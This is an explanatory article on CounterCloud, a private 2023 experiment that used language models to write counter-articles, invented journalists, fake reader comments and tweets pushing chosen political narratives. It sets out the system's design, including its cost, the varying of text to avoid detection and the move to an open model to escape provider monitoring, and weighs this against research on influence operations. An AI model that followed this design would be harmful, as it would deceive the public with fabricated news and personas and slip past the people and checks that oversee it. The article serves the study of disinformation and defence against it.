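# CounterCloud: the 2023 demonstration of an automated AI disinformation system

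## Propaganda and language models before CounterCloud

CounterCloud was an experimental system that used artificial intelligence to produce political disinformation, meaning false or misleading material spread to deceive people. A developer known as Nea Paw says they built it in spring 2023 to see whether large language models (AI systems, trained on text, that write and analyse language on request) could run a propaganda outlet without human operators. Nea Paw kept the articles behind a password, never posted the tweets and never released the system.

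By 2023, governments had been paying people to produce propaganda for years, and researchers had spent at least two years studying how much of that work could be automated.

### The work of an influence operation

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert attempt to change what a public believes or does. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines it by the deception involved, regardless of whether the message is true, so spreading a true story through a fake local resident still counts. Some operators want to persuade people, while others want to rouse those who already agree. Some only want to distract an audience from a story that would hurt the sponsor, and the quality of any single post hardly matters for that purpose.

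Whatever its aim, a propaganda campaign needs someone to choose the audience and topic, and then a great deal of writing. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) divides the writing into four stages: a news article that makes the claim, invented social media users with names and biographies to spread it, posts by those users about the article, and further replies that make it look as if people care. Operators call each invented identity a persona, and keeping one believable over months takes continuing work. None of this guarantees reach, the number of real people who see the result.

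Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg company financed by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, is the usual benchmark for how much human labour online propaganda requires. It ran influence operations for the Russian government from 2013 to 2018, including a campaign around the 2016 US presidential election. Saletta, Stearne and Ebbott (2023), in *Understanding Mass Influence*, put its staff at roughly 400 to 600 at a time and its budget at about $1.25 million a month. It had the departments of a digital marketing firm: content, graphics, data analysis, search engine optimisation, IT and finance. Managers monitored social media and gave writers daily briefs on themes and targets. The writers worked 12-hour shifts, five days a week, and had to produce at least 135 posts or comments per shift, as well as blog posts. Each ran several Facebook or Twitter accounts, had to reach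 500 followers by the end of the first month, and was fined for missing the posting quota. They often worked in threes: one posted something provocative, a second argued back, and a third added a link to a pro-Russian news site.

Williams and colleagues, drawing on a 2021 report, give a much smaller output figure of almost 1,000 pieces of content a week from a team of 400 people at the height of the 2016 campaign. That can't be everything the IRA produced, because a single writer meeting the quota would turn out 675 posts in a five-day week, and two would pass 1,000. The lower figure presumably counts only some of the material aimed at Americans, which matters when comparing it with the output of an automated system.

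Building an audience was a separate task. According to Saletta and colleagues, IRA staff drew people in with harmless feel-good posts, bought targeted advertisements, and impersonated American groups. One Twitter account posing as Tennessee Republicans gathered some 100,000 followers. Automated accounts then repeated the chosen messages. Twitter eventually linked 3,841 staff-run accounts and up to 50,000 automated ones to the operation. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian material over two years. Nea Paw put the cost of running CounterCloud at under $400 a month, far less than the IRA's budget, but that did not include any of this audience-building.

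Researchers still disagree about what the IRA achieved. The most direct test of its effect on voters is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed carried about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most users had fewer Russian posts than that average suggests, because 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures. Strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and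 changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

This is good evidence on a narrow question. The data are observational and cover only Twitter, and Eady and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign can also work through the domestic uproar it provokes. Saletta and colleagues argue that the number of converted voters is the wrong measure, since the main aim seems to have been to create long-term doubt and division. A few offline effects can also be traced to the campaign. In 2016, IRA staff posing as American activists organised a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and real people came to both. Still, on the one platform where anyone has measured it closely, a campaign with hundreds of staff and tens of millions of potential viewers had no visible effect on votes. This is a reason to doubt that cheaper and more plentiful text would by itself mean more influence.

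### What a language model does

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and run an enormous quantity of writing through it. At each point the network predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word slightly more likely. After enough rounds, a user can supply an opening and let the network continue it, adding each predicted word to the text before predicting the next.

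A single language model can do a surprising range of tasks by continuing a text sensibly, such as summarising an article, translating it or writing a tweet in a given style. A second, much cheaper round of training on selected examples, called fine-tuning, makes a model better at following instructions or doing a particular job.

Goldstein and colleagues list several faults in the language models of 2022. The models tended to become incoherent over long passages, were limited to about 1,500 words, produced invented facts, and had no information about events after their training text ended. Invented facts are not much of a drawback for someone producing disinformation. The lack of current information is a serious one because so much propaganda responds to the day's news, although ordinary software can partly make up for it by supplying a recent article with each request.

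How people can access a language model matters as much as what it can do. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers. Customers send requests and get text back, and the developer can watch for misuse and ban accounts. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of the early 2020s, was hosted. An open model is a set of files that people can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it. In September 2022 the largest open model was BLOOM, with 175 billion parameters, and the largest private models were two to three times that size. Size is only a rough guide to ability, though, and much smaller open models already rivalled GPT-3 on several tasks.

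A propagandist therefore had to choose between a hosted model, which wrote better text but let the provider monitor its use, and a privately run model, which wrote somewhat worse text. That monitoring was imperfect. Goldstein and colleagues point out that political actors increasingly hire marketing and public relations firms to run their campaigns, and such firms have many legitimate reasons to hold an account. Nea Paw later tried both kinds of model.

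### The January 2023 forecast

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the first careful study of language models as propaganda tools in 2021, when it examined GPT-3. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* called a flood of automated deception plausible but not inevitable. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), the researchers concluded that no autonomous system at the time could replace the entire Internet Research Agency (IRA), and that the danger lay in pairing the software with experienced human operators.

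Goldstein and colleagues published their much longer assessment in January 2023, about three months before Nea Paw started building. Researchers from CSET, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI collaborated on it, following a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021. CounterCloud would first run on OpenAI's models. The researchers organised their expectations around three questions disinformation researchers commonly ask about a campaign: who is behind it, how they operate and what they put out.

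The researchers expected more actors to run propaganda campaigns. If text cost less, more groups could afford a campaign, and firms that sell propaganda as a service would gain an edge by automating. They cited small precedents. A Harvard medical student had submitted comments written with GPT-2, GPT-3's weaker predecessor, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. In another case, a researcher had fine-tuned an open model on posts from the message board 4chan and then posted more than 30,000 of its outputs there.

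Language models would first let propagandists produce more text, by replacing or assisting human writers. Expensive tactics, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it to others, would become cheaper. New tactics might also appear, especially chatbots that argue with one person at a time or articles rewritten for each reader. In one experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. On some topics the legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often than the students', and on others the response rates were indistinguishable.

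They expected propaganda content to read better and be harder to spot. Misused idioms can expose foreign operators, and identical posts can expose networks of fake accounts. A language model can word every message differently, which removes the repeated text and makes misused idioms less likely. The most relevant example for CounterCloud is the Inside Syria Media Center, a website that was a front for Russian military intelligence and published articles under the names of invented journalists. It was exposed when an editor at another publication noticed that these journalists were plagiarising one another. Operators with links to the IRA later hired real freelancers to write for a front outlet, but the freelancers also became suspicious. A language model can write long articles in seconds, so operators would not need to plagiarise or hire freelancers.

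Behind all three expectations sits a claim about cost, which Goldstein and colleagues set out in a short calculation. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *h* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *r* the number of machine-written posts a person can check in an hour, *p* the share of machine posts good enough to use, and *c* the cost of generating one post. A human post costs *w/h*. A usable machine post costs (*c* + *w/r*)/*p*, because the operator must generate and check 1/*p* posts on average to get one worth keeping. With an existing model *c* is close to zero, and the machine wins whenever

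*r/h* > 1/*p*.

If only one in five machine-written posts is usable, a language model saves money when a worker can check more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, which is not hard. At $10 an hour, a worker who can write ten posts or check sixty in an hour produces human-written posts for $1.00 each and usable machine-written posts for about 83 cents.

That is a modest saving, and nearly all of the remaining cost is the reviewer's time. Removing the reviewer cuts the cost per post to almost nothing, but the unusable posts then go out with the rest. An operator who uses a fully autonomous system, one that runs without human action between start and stop, is betting that *p* has risen high enough for those posts not to matter. Goldstein and colleagues doubted that models were reliable enough to run autonomously on complicated tasks, but allowed that incoherent tweets might be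 good enough if the goal were only to cause chaos around a topic.

"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" expressed high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations. Its projections about the technical path were more cautious, and it explicitly presented them as plausible futures, not forecasts. It also listed several unknowns: whether new abilities, such as sustained persuasive argument, would emerge as a side effect of ordinary research; whether propagandists would do better with specially trained models than with general ones, and whether they would invest in them at all; whether governments or industries would establish norms against such use; and when easy tools for generating text would reach the public.

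The last of these was resolved almost at once. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks before the report came out. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two of the hosted models that Williams and colleagues later tested, followed in March 2023. Willingness to use AI was also less uncertain than it seemed, since Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) says influence networks linked to China and Russia were using AI tools by 2022 at the latest.

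In their 2023 analysis, Goldstein and colleagues argued that a propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a means of distributing what it writes, and an audience that the material can sway. By the spring of 2023, a competent developer could get the first two by paying for access to a model or downloading one. Goldstein and colleagues had also outlined the likely design of a system like CounterCloud, suggesting that a "more prosaic path" to new capabilities would be to combine models with ordinary automation. They left open whether anyone would build such a system and how well it would work.

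### Nea Paw's account

In the video that introduced CounterCloud, its narrator, Nea Paw, claims to be an analyst and engineer living in a country outside the Western intelligence alliance. They say they spent the end of 2022 investigating online disinformation and influence campaigns, as AI was taking off. They thought reading and writing fake news articles was exactly what language models were good at. Many people were discussing AI disinformation, but Nea Paw considered the discussion easy and a little lazy, and wanted to build such a system and watch it work.

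IT World Canada's *Researcher build AI propaganda machine to highlight the evils of disinformation* describes Nea Paw as a cybersecurity professional who chose to stay anonymous and wanted to show how such a system could manipulate public opinion. This motive is slightly more public-spirited than the curiosity given in the video, but compatible with it. The journalist MJ Banias presented CounterCloud at the Canadian security conference Hackfest in October 2023, and the programme entry for the talk (Banias, 2023, *Hacking Reality*) answers "No" to whether the speaker is releasing a tool. Nea Paw's profession, location and reasons are self-reported and remain unverified.

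## Spring 2023: how the system was built and tested

Nea Paw started in the first week of April 2023 with a program that had a single function. They gave it the web address of an article they wanted to oppose. The program fetched the text and sent it to ChatGPT with instructions to write a counter-article that rebutted the original. In the video, Nea Paw says this worked surprisingly well.

Fetching the article gave ChatGPT recent news it otherwise lacked. The article also supplied a topic and claims to argue with, so the model never had to find a subject. At the Internet Research Agency, managers assigned subjects in their daily briefs.

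### From a rebuttal to a newspaper

Nea Paw first added more ways for the program to respond to an article. Its counter-articles could cast doubt on the original's accuracy or include stories and historical events that the language model made up at Nea Paw's request.

The program also varied the tone, style and structure of the articles at random to make them harder to spot, since a reader may well suspect a machine if thirty articles on one site are all built the same way. Nea Paw found it easy to add languages other than English. Varying the text doesn't hide a network's web hosting or the hours at which its accounts post, which investigators can also use to trace it. Nea Paw never had to deal with that because the site stayed private.

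Nea Paw built a gatekeeper, a module that decided whether an incoming article was worth answering. Without it, the program would answer every article it received and soon produce something absurd. Nea Paw's example is disputing the final score of a football match. Banias describes the gatekeeper in the programme entry for the Hackfest talk as the part that "decides what content to target".

The gatekeeper judged only incoming material. Nea Paw describes no module for checking finished articles, and no person checked them once the system was running. Goldstein and colleagues calculate that reviewers' wages make up nearly all the cost of usable machine-written propaganda. CounterCloud avoided that cost by skipping review. Banias also cites speed as a reason for removing people, since nearly every AI-assisted campaign at the time still needed them.

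Nea Paw then worked on making the counter-articles look like the output of a news organisation. The program created a fake journalist to match an article's likely location and language, with a name, a biography and a photo. Articles credited to the Inside Syria Media Center's invented journalists had plagiarised one another, but CounterCloud could generate new text instead.

Some articles came with an audio clip of a newsreader reading a summary, and Nea Paw added a CounterCloud jingle for fun. The program reused the photo from the original article where it could. If the photo had text over it, an AI image service made a new one. Later, Nea Paw had the program put fake reader comments under some articles.

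They left some articles without audio, some without comments and some without a picture. Nea Paw doesn't state the reason, but real news sites are uneven in the same way, and a full set of features on every page would look odd.

### Adding Twitter

Once the site looked like a newspaper, Nea Paw needed a way to direct people to it. Nea Paw chose Twitter, partly because its structure was easy to understand and partly because people in politics used it heavily. The existing method needed only minor changes. The program read a chosen user's tweets, the gatekeeper selected which ones to answer, and the language model wrote the replies. If a tweet already supported the system's side, the program marked it for a like or a retweet.

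CounterCloud now generated articles, fictional people, tweets and replies, which covered most of the writing that Williams and colleagues later divided into four stages. It did not build an audience. Nea Paw describes no step for opening Twitter accounts, giving them a history or attracting followers, which IRA writers had to do. Mostly, people see a reply from an unknown account only if they open the original tweet and scroll down, so this part of the design would probably have brought few readers to the site without much extra work.

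### Giving the system a side

Nea Paw noticed very early in the project that if CounterCloud only rebutted articles, its readers would find no consistent message. It would argue against a pro-Russian article in the morning and an anti-Russian one in the afternoon. Nea Paw decided that the system needed an ideology: a set of values to promote and, perhaps more importantly, a set to oppose.

They wrote these down as narratives, political messages that the system was to support or attack. The gatekeeper compared articles with these narratives. The system was to write counter-articles to those that matched an opposed narrative and pass on those that matched a promoted one.

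Nea Paw then hand-picked a set of RSS feeds to give the system a steady supply of articles that would match one list or the other. RSS feeds are files that news sites update automatically with links to their latest articles. For Twitter, Nea Paw made two lists of accounts, one of users who usually agreed with the chosen ideology and one of users who usually opposed it. A person therefore made the main political decisions in advance by choosing the narratives and sources, and the software applied those decisions to each new item.

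Nea Paw says this way of generating content worked remarkably well because disagreeing with someone is much easier than coming up with a fresh argument. A drawback they don't mention is that a system that mostly reacts lets its opponents choose the subject, and each rebuttal repeats some of the claim it attacks. Propagandists who want to start a rumour, or distract people from a story by talking about something else, would need a different design.

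Nea Paw could have tested the system on any narratives, and chose Russia against the United States because Russian state media publish so much that the system had a new article to counter every few minutes. CounterCloud took the American side. Nea Paw also made it pro-Biden and anti-Trump, so that it would counter articles by Western journalists too.

Analysts at the security firm PGI name three of the sources: the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and the American news site The Daily Beast. The Daily Beast has often been hostile to Trump, so it presumably supplied more articles to promote than to rebut. The software did not depend on these choices, so someone could have used it with different lists to run a pro-Russian outlet.

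### One article's route through the system

A real news report can illustrate how the parts fitted together, although there is no evidence that CounterCloud processed it. On 4 May 2023 the Russian state news agency TASS reported a statement by Vladimir Vasilyev, who led the ruling party's group in the lower house of Russia's parliament. Vasilyev described a drone attack on the Kremlin, railway sabotage and several other incidents as terrorism, and blamed them on "the Kiev regime and its sponsors".

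If the TASS feed was on Nea Paw's list, the program would find the link to the new report and fetch the text. The gatekeeper would then compare the text with the narratives, a check that would reject an irrelevant article such as a football result. This report accuses Ukraine and its Western backers of terrorism, which clearly supports the Russian side, so the gatekeeper would let it through.

The program now picks an approach, a tone and a structure for the reply, and sends the text to the language model with matching instructions. The reply to this report might mildly question the evidence or, more dishonestly, describe an incident that never happened. When the model returns the counter-article, the program adds the byline of an invented journalist who suits the story's language and location. It reuses the photo if there is no text across it, and may add an audio summary and a few comments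 from invented readers.

The Twitter part of the system uses its own list. If Sputnik's account tweets the same accusation, the gatekeeper evaluates the tweet and the model writes a short reply. In a real campaign, the program would then publish the article and send the reply, but in Nea Paw's tests both appeared only on the private site.

The video includes one of CounterCloud's audio clips, in which the newsreader reports Vasilyev's accusation that Kyiv was behind attacks in Russia and then says that the claims lack evidence. A sincere journalist could have written the same thing. The deception is that the newspaper and its staff are invented.

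### The three-day test

By the start of May 2023, a month after the first counter-article, Nea Paw had a version that could run by itself. Business Insider's *A developer built a 'propaganda machine' using OpenAI tech* (2023) says reaching this stage took two months, but according to the video, the whole project took two months, including a later rebuild.

Accounts also differ on the number of people involved. Nea Paw says that one developer built the May version and that the whole project took two people, but doesn't explain what the second person did. PGI mentions two engineers. *In The Debrief on AI-Powered Disinformation & CounterCloud*, by the writer Tim Boucher, describes a single person with a limited budget.

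Nea Paw then let the system run for three days on OpenAI's commercial models without human action. It chose articles and tweets from the listed sources, wrote the answers, added the bylines and other extras, and marked friendly material for promotion. People had already written the instructions and chosen the narratives and sources.

Nea Paw calls the articles convincing, the tweets even better and the audio clips highly shareable. The claim about the clips was untested, because nobody outside the project had a chance to share them. Paw also mentions a few missteps, and says they adjusted the instructions and the connecting software a few times. If nobody touched the system for three days, those adjustments must have come before or after the run. Paw doesn't say in the video what the missteps were, though a list of them would be more useful to anyone assessing the system than general praise.

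The project reported producing about 20 articles and 50 tweets a day. Fifty tweets is less than half the number of short posts that one Internet Research Agency writer was expected to produce in a shift. But 20 full articles a day would be a lot for one person, and the program could run overnight for very little money.

Twenty articles a day is also a small share of what the system must have received. If Russian outlets supplied an article every five minutes, it received almost 300 a day from them alone. Either the gatekeeper rejected most of them or Nea Paw limited the number of answers to save money. If Nea Paw's claim that 90% of the content was convincing is right, about two articles a day were unconvincing, and there was no reviewer to remove them.

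### Rebuilding on an open model

The commercial version depended on OpenAI. Nea Paw wanted to try an open model on their own equipment so that their instructions would stay private, the model would have no safety restrictions, and they could customise it. They didn't have to switch, since OpenAI's safeguards had never given them much trouble, and in the video they mention no warning or ban from the company.

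They hesitated, because redoing finished work was much less exciting than doing it the first time, but went ahead. It was a lot harder than they expected and took another two weeks. They had to rewrite every instruction and change much of the software around the model. Two language models can respond quite differently to the same request, so instructions tuned to one often fail on another, and any program that relies on answers in a certain form has to change as well.

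Nea Paw also tested whether the new version would write hate speech, and it readily produced a lot of it. They found this upsetting and describe it as a low point in the project. In the end they kept hateful material out of the articles and confined it to one of the seven types of fake reader comment.

They also tried conspiracy theories, using five basic types. Nea Paw says the model handled them well enough but that they seemed out of place in a newspaper article, so these also went into the comments. PGI thinks the AI struggled to fit such material smoothly into news-style writing. Nea Paw's explanation seems at least as likely, because a sober news report and a conspiracy theory are hard for anyone to combine, and the model had no difficulty producing the theories in a form that suited them.

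The open-model version then ran for two days with the same narratives and sources as before. Nea Paw says it worked "almost as well" as the commercial version. They thought ChatGPT might be slightly better, and expected the difference to stop mattering within a year.

This was a loose comparison. The two versions ran on different days and so responded to different news, and Nea Paw doesn't mention scoring the articles or having outsiders read them. Nea Paw also doesn't name the open model in the video, so nobody can repeat the test from the video alone. But a propagandist only needs writing that passes on a website or in a tweet, and Nea Paw was in a good position to judge whether the open model could produce it.

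Privacy required two weeks of work and a small loss of quality for CounterCloud. The Russian propaganda network CopyCop later made a similar trade-off by running its own models based on Meta's Llama 3, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025).

### What Nea Paw held back

Nea Paw never released any of this material during the project. The generated pages were all behind a password, and the program displayed its tweets on the site without sending them. Nea Paw was very tempted to put the system live and see how people engaged with it, but decided that this would mean actively pushing out disinformation, with no way of knowing where it would end up.

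Nea Paw never switched on the part of the system meant to disseminate disinformation, but some later descriptions make this unclear. SOFX's *The Rise of AI-Driven Disinformation Highlighted by CounterCloud* (2023) says that Sputnik's tweets in May "received rebuttals from an AI-driven account", which sounds like a public exchange. Banias writes that the system was designed to generate and disseminate disinformation, which is a fair description of the design but doesn't show that only the first function was used. PGI is more exact in calling the website sandboxed, meaning cut off from the outside world. Boucher likewise refers to "an apparently controlled setting".

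CounterCloud read real articles and tweets as they appeared, but its own material stayed on its site. The tests therefore showed whether the software could keep up with live news for a few days, but not what would happen once its material left the site. Twitter had no CounterCloud accounts to detect or suspend, and the people CounterCloud argued against had no chance to respond.

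## August to October 2023: the press reports and how far the claims hold

By the end of August 2023, The Debrief and Wired had reported on CounterCloud. The Debrief's *Inside CounterCloud* came first and described it as a fully autonomous disinformation system that readers had never heard of. SOFX published a summary of Wired's article on 31 August. Business Insider published an article based on Wired's reporting and Nea Paw's video on 3 September, and IT World Canada then condensed that article. Banias, who presented the project at Hackfest on 14 October, credits The Debrief with breaking the story.

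According to SOFX's summary, Wired placed CounterCloud within a wider change in political campaigning. The summary mentions an AI-generated Republican National Committee video attacking Joe Biden and a new OpenAI policy against large-scale, tailored disinformation. Business Insider quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the power of persuasion aimed at one person at a time. CounterCloud raised a different worry, because its articles were the same for every reader and Nea Paw describes no attempt to tailor a reply to its recipient.

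The later reports drew on Wired, the video or one another, so their agreement on a figure is not further evidence for it. Business Insider quoted Nea Paw's claim that the content was convincing 90% of the time, and IT World Canada repeated the figure without comment.

Retellings also introduced errors. SOFX, for example, wrongly reported a public Twitter exchange with Sputnik. Business Insider correctly reported three days later that the system was not live.

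CounterCloud's two months included development, and the unattended tests lasted three days and two days. Banias calls it "a two month online experiment", PGI writes that the project ran over two months, and Nea Paw describes it in the video as producing content around the clock, seven days a week. Readers could easily and wrongly conclude that the software had worked unattended for the full two months. Some faults would take longer to appear than the tests lasted. For example, an invented journalist might contradict an article from the previous month, or readers might start to notice repeated arguments.

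### What the $400 covered

In the video, Nea Paw puts the running cost at less than $400 a month. SOFX reported this as about $400 in total, and the web address of the Wired article it links to contains the words "400 dollars to build". Another figure in circulation is $800 for the two months, which is consistent with the monthly running cost. Neither total is the cost of building the system, because both leave out the labor.

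The monthly figure is uncertain because CounterCloud never ran unattended for a month. Nea Paw presumably projected the cost from shorter runs or development bills. At $400 a month, the three-day test would have cost about $40.

Twenty articles a day is 600 a month, or about 67 cents each if the articles account for the whole $400. Counting the 50 daily tweets brings the average down to 19 cents an item. The project also estimated that $4,000 a month would pay for 200 articles a day, countering more than 40 news outlets, which is again 67 cents an article. Nea Paw seems to have multiplied everything by ten, and there is no sign that they tested the larger system. It might have been cheaper per article, since some costs would not grow with output. But someone would have had to find and maintain many more sources, and a person checking the results would have had ten times as much to read.

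Writing probably accounted for a small part of the 67 cents. At the time, OpenAI charged six or seven cents for an 800-word article from GPT-4, its most capable model. The rest presumably went on pictures, audio, servers, and the gatekeeper's reading of articles it rejected. Nea Paw gives no breakdown in the video.

Labour is the largest omission. Two people working full time for two months would put in about 640 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is $32,000, or 80 months of running costs. This may be too high, since Nea Paw doesn't say how many hours either person worked. It is also a one-off cost, which an operator could spread over years of use or several campaigns. For a single short campaign, though, the developers' time would cost far more than the software.

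*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) provides a better basis for comparing machines with human writers. Musser, a researcher at CSET, put numbers into the kind of calculation that Goldstein and colleagues had set out in January. From job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda firms, Musser estimated wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Nobody knew how much faster a worker could check a machine's post than write one, so Musser assumed it was two to ten times faster. Musser then ran a simulation using 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges.

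On average, a human-written post cost 44 cents. A machine-written post that nobody checked cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents, so full automation was always cheaper. If a person checked every post, using the machine saved money once about 25% of its posts were usable. The inputs were very uncertain, so the 95% range for that figure was 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, roughly two-thirds of its writing costs.

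Musser's formula also gives the cost of review. At the midpoint of each range, and assuming 90% of posts are usable, a checked post costs about eight cents, nearly seven of which go to the reviewer. An unchecked post costs about one cent.

Even if the true figure were 60% rather than Nea Paw's 90%, a propagandist with a human reviewer would still save money under nearly all of Musser's assumptions. The figure matters much more to someone who wants to do without the reviewer, as CounterCloud was meant to show was possible. Musser thought most operators would keep a person involved, because consistency and quality matter to most campaigns, except those meant only to distract.

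Musser's estimates are for short social media posts, and a model that writes good tweets may do worse at full articles. The estimates also leave out the cost of accounts and distribution, and Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing for it. PGI suggests that a live version could easily have earned back its running costs from advertisements on the website, but it would have needed readers first.

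### "Convincing" 90% of the time

PGI objected that the developers never said what they were measuring "convincing" against and gave no context for the percentage. Nea Paw also does not say who judged the material or how much of it they judged. At the reported rate, the two unattended runs would have produced about 100 articles and 250 tweets, enough for a rough estimate if independent readers had graded them.

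The claim is plausible if "convincing" means that Nea Paw thought an item was good enough to publish. Musser cites an experiment with the older GPT-3 in which 16 of 18 generated propaganda articles (89%) were relevant to the point the researchers wanted to make. Musser calls this a low threshold. CounterCloud had newer models and a real article to work from each time, so it could well have met a similar standard. But a developer's own pass rate is weak evidence of how strangers would react.

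Williams and colleagues tested whether people would mistake machine-written election disinformation for human writing. They first gave 13 language models 2,200 requests for false or politically slanted material about British elections, such as a claim that the voting date had changed or that a member of parliament had misused campaign funds. Only three models refused more than a tenth of the requests in any category. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused none, which fits Nea Paw's remark that OpenAI's safeguards had caused little trouble. Much of the requested material looked harmless out of context, so this was not a severe test of the safeguards.

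The researchers then recruited 2,340 people in Britain between March and June 2024. Each participant saw work from one model mixed with an equal amount written by people, and labelled every item as human or AI. The items included openings of news articles, profiles of invented social media users, posts and replies. For nine of the 13 models, participants labelled the AI-written items as human more than half the time. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, had the highest rate at 62%, followed by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%.

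Those scores can't be compared directly with Nea Paw's 90%. Two models scored higher than the human writers, so even real human writing fell well short of 90% on this test. Participants also knew that half the items came from a machine and saw 15 examples from the same model at each stage, which gave them a chance to learn its patterns. Someone scrolling through Twitter has less reason to be suspicious. On the other hand, the news items were only two sentences long, while CounterCloud wrote full articles, which give a model more room to make mistakes.

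The results support Nea Paw in one respect. Paw thought the tweets were even better than the articles, and 11 of the 13 models got their highest scores on posts or replies. The models had more trouble with local detail. Ten did worst in the experiment about a changed voting date, which recruited Londoners and used London material. CounterCloud avoided much of that difficulty because its test was about Russia and the United States and took its topics from international news.

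Passing as human is also different from being believed. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitale and colleagues, who showed 697 people true and false tweets. Participants recognised false tweets slightly less often when GPT-3 had written them, with average scores of 0.89 against 0.92 for false tweets written by people. Bashardoust and colleagues' participants, by contrast, rated AI-generated fake news as less accurate than fake news written by people. In both studies, people judged texts that researchers had shown them, whereas CounterCloud had no readers. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had made real influence campaigns faster and larger, but that the quality of their content stayed low.

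### The argument over release

Nea Paw had kept CounterCloud private to avoid spreading disinformation, but argued at the end of the video that putting the website online would do more good if it was clearly labelled as disinformation in progress. Visitors would see both the finished newspaper and the system behind it, and could enter their own narratives and news feeds. Nea Paw hoped that this would make the technology seem less magical. They also thought it would be more dangerous for one country to have a perfect disinformation machine while the rest had no experience of AI at all.

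The trouble with this proposal is that it lets visitors choose the narratives. Anyone could generate articles and copy them to another site without the label. A fixed demonstration that used only Nea Paw's narratives and showed how each article was made would teach the public nearly as much and help a propagandist much less.

Boucher wanted to make such tools open source, so that anyone could inspect, copy and change the software. In a statement for The Debrief, which used only part of it, he called CounterCloud the first known proof that someone had automated political argument in this way at scale. He thought it prudent to assume that intelligence agencies had already built something similar. If they had, he reasoned, keeping this version private would protect nobody from them and would only stop outsiders from studying how such systems work. He also expected a better balance if people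 with many different views had the tools than if a few powerful organisations did. He trusted that competition more than regulation or watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-generated text.

His argument about study is stronger than his argument about competition, because researchers can't examine the faults of software they can't see. The argument about competition assumes that large organisations get their advantage from the writing tool. If Musser is right that accounts often cost more than content, free software would leave much of that advantage in place. Readers also seem unlikely to benefit from several automated newspapers publishing opposing articles, since the disagreement wouldn't make any of the articles true. Boucher thought the clearest financial motive for using such tools was spam and advertising revenue, and that operators who only wanted money would promote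 whichever politics brought the most traffic.

Because the system stayed private, Nea Paw never found out whether it "would really work in the wild", and nobody could use the public's response to settle PGI's question about what "convincing" meant.

Nea Paw had safer ways to learn more, though. Williams and colleagues obtained consent from their participants, told them that the material was fictional and removed the politician's name. Nea Paw could have tested a sample of articles in much the same way without publishing anything. Another option was to simulate a campaign, as Olejnik later did. *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* describes AI agents that published material on a simulated social platform, observed who encountered it, measured progress towards their goals and used the results to decide what to do next. By calling this the first such operation,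 Olejnik implies a stricter standard for autonomy than producing articles unattended. CounterCloud had no comparable way of learning from an audience. A simulated platform can't show how real people would behave, but it can test parts of a campaign that Nea Paw left switched off.

### Nea Paw's five remedies

Nea Paw suggested five responses to automated disinformation:

- AI detection built into web browsers
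- warnings from platforms when users meet AI-generated content
- detection of harmful content by the companies that provide the models
- regulation of powerful AI
- public education

They had doubts about most of these and expected that society would need some combination of them.

They objected that detection would produce another antivirus industry, with one side writing rules and the other learning to get around them. Browser tools and platform warnings both depend on detection working often enough for their labels to be useful. Even an accurate AI label wouldn't show whether a text is part of a covert campaign, because many honest people also use language models to write.

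Model providers can see more, because they have the requests as well as the results. But Nea Paw thought that blaming OpenAI for CounterCloud would be like blaming Google for phishing because it made Gmail. The comparison is a little too generous to OpenAI, because its model wrote the articles, while Gmail only carries messages that other people have written. Email providers are expected to block phishing anyway.

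The more serious difficulty is that a propagandist can switch to another model. Musser considered a hosted model that produced usable posts 75% of the time, where each detection took up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. If the only alternative was to write everything by hand, the provider would need about a 4% chance of catching each post to make the operator give up on the model. If an open model that was usable 70% of the time was available, the operator would switch at a much lower chance of detection. Even ideal monitoring could then add only about $740,000 to the cost of ten million posts, with a wide 95% range of $44,000 to $3 million. Nea Paw's two-week move to an open model is a small example of such a switch. Switching has since become easier. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) reports that strong propaganda capabilities are within reach of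 individuals with ordinary computers.

Open models were also Nea Paw's main reason for doubting regulation. Nea Paw compared regulation to the 1990s export controls on encryption, and expected unrestricted models to remain available underground if they disappeared from public view. Boucher also expected problems, with uneven rules and enforcement across countries. PGI disagreed and called for clear regulations covering both developers and users. Open models are a strong objection to rules meant to keep the technology away from everyone who might abuse it, but a weaker one to rules for large platforms, which control the accounts and recommendations that a propagandist needs whichever model wrote the text.

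Education is the only remedy that Nea Paw, PGI and Boucher all supported. Nea Paw spoke of inoculating people by showing them how the material is made, and expected the public to grow resistant to AI persuasion as it had to advertising, which Nea Paw thought people now barely notice. The comparison is not very reassuring, because companies still pay for advertisements, presumably because they work.

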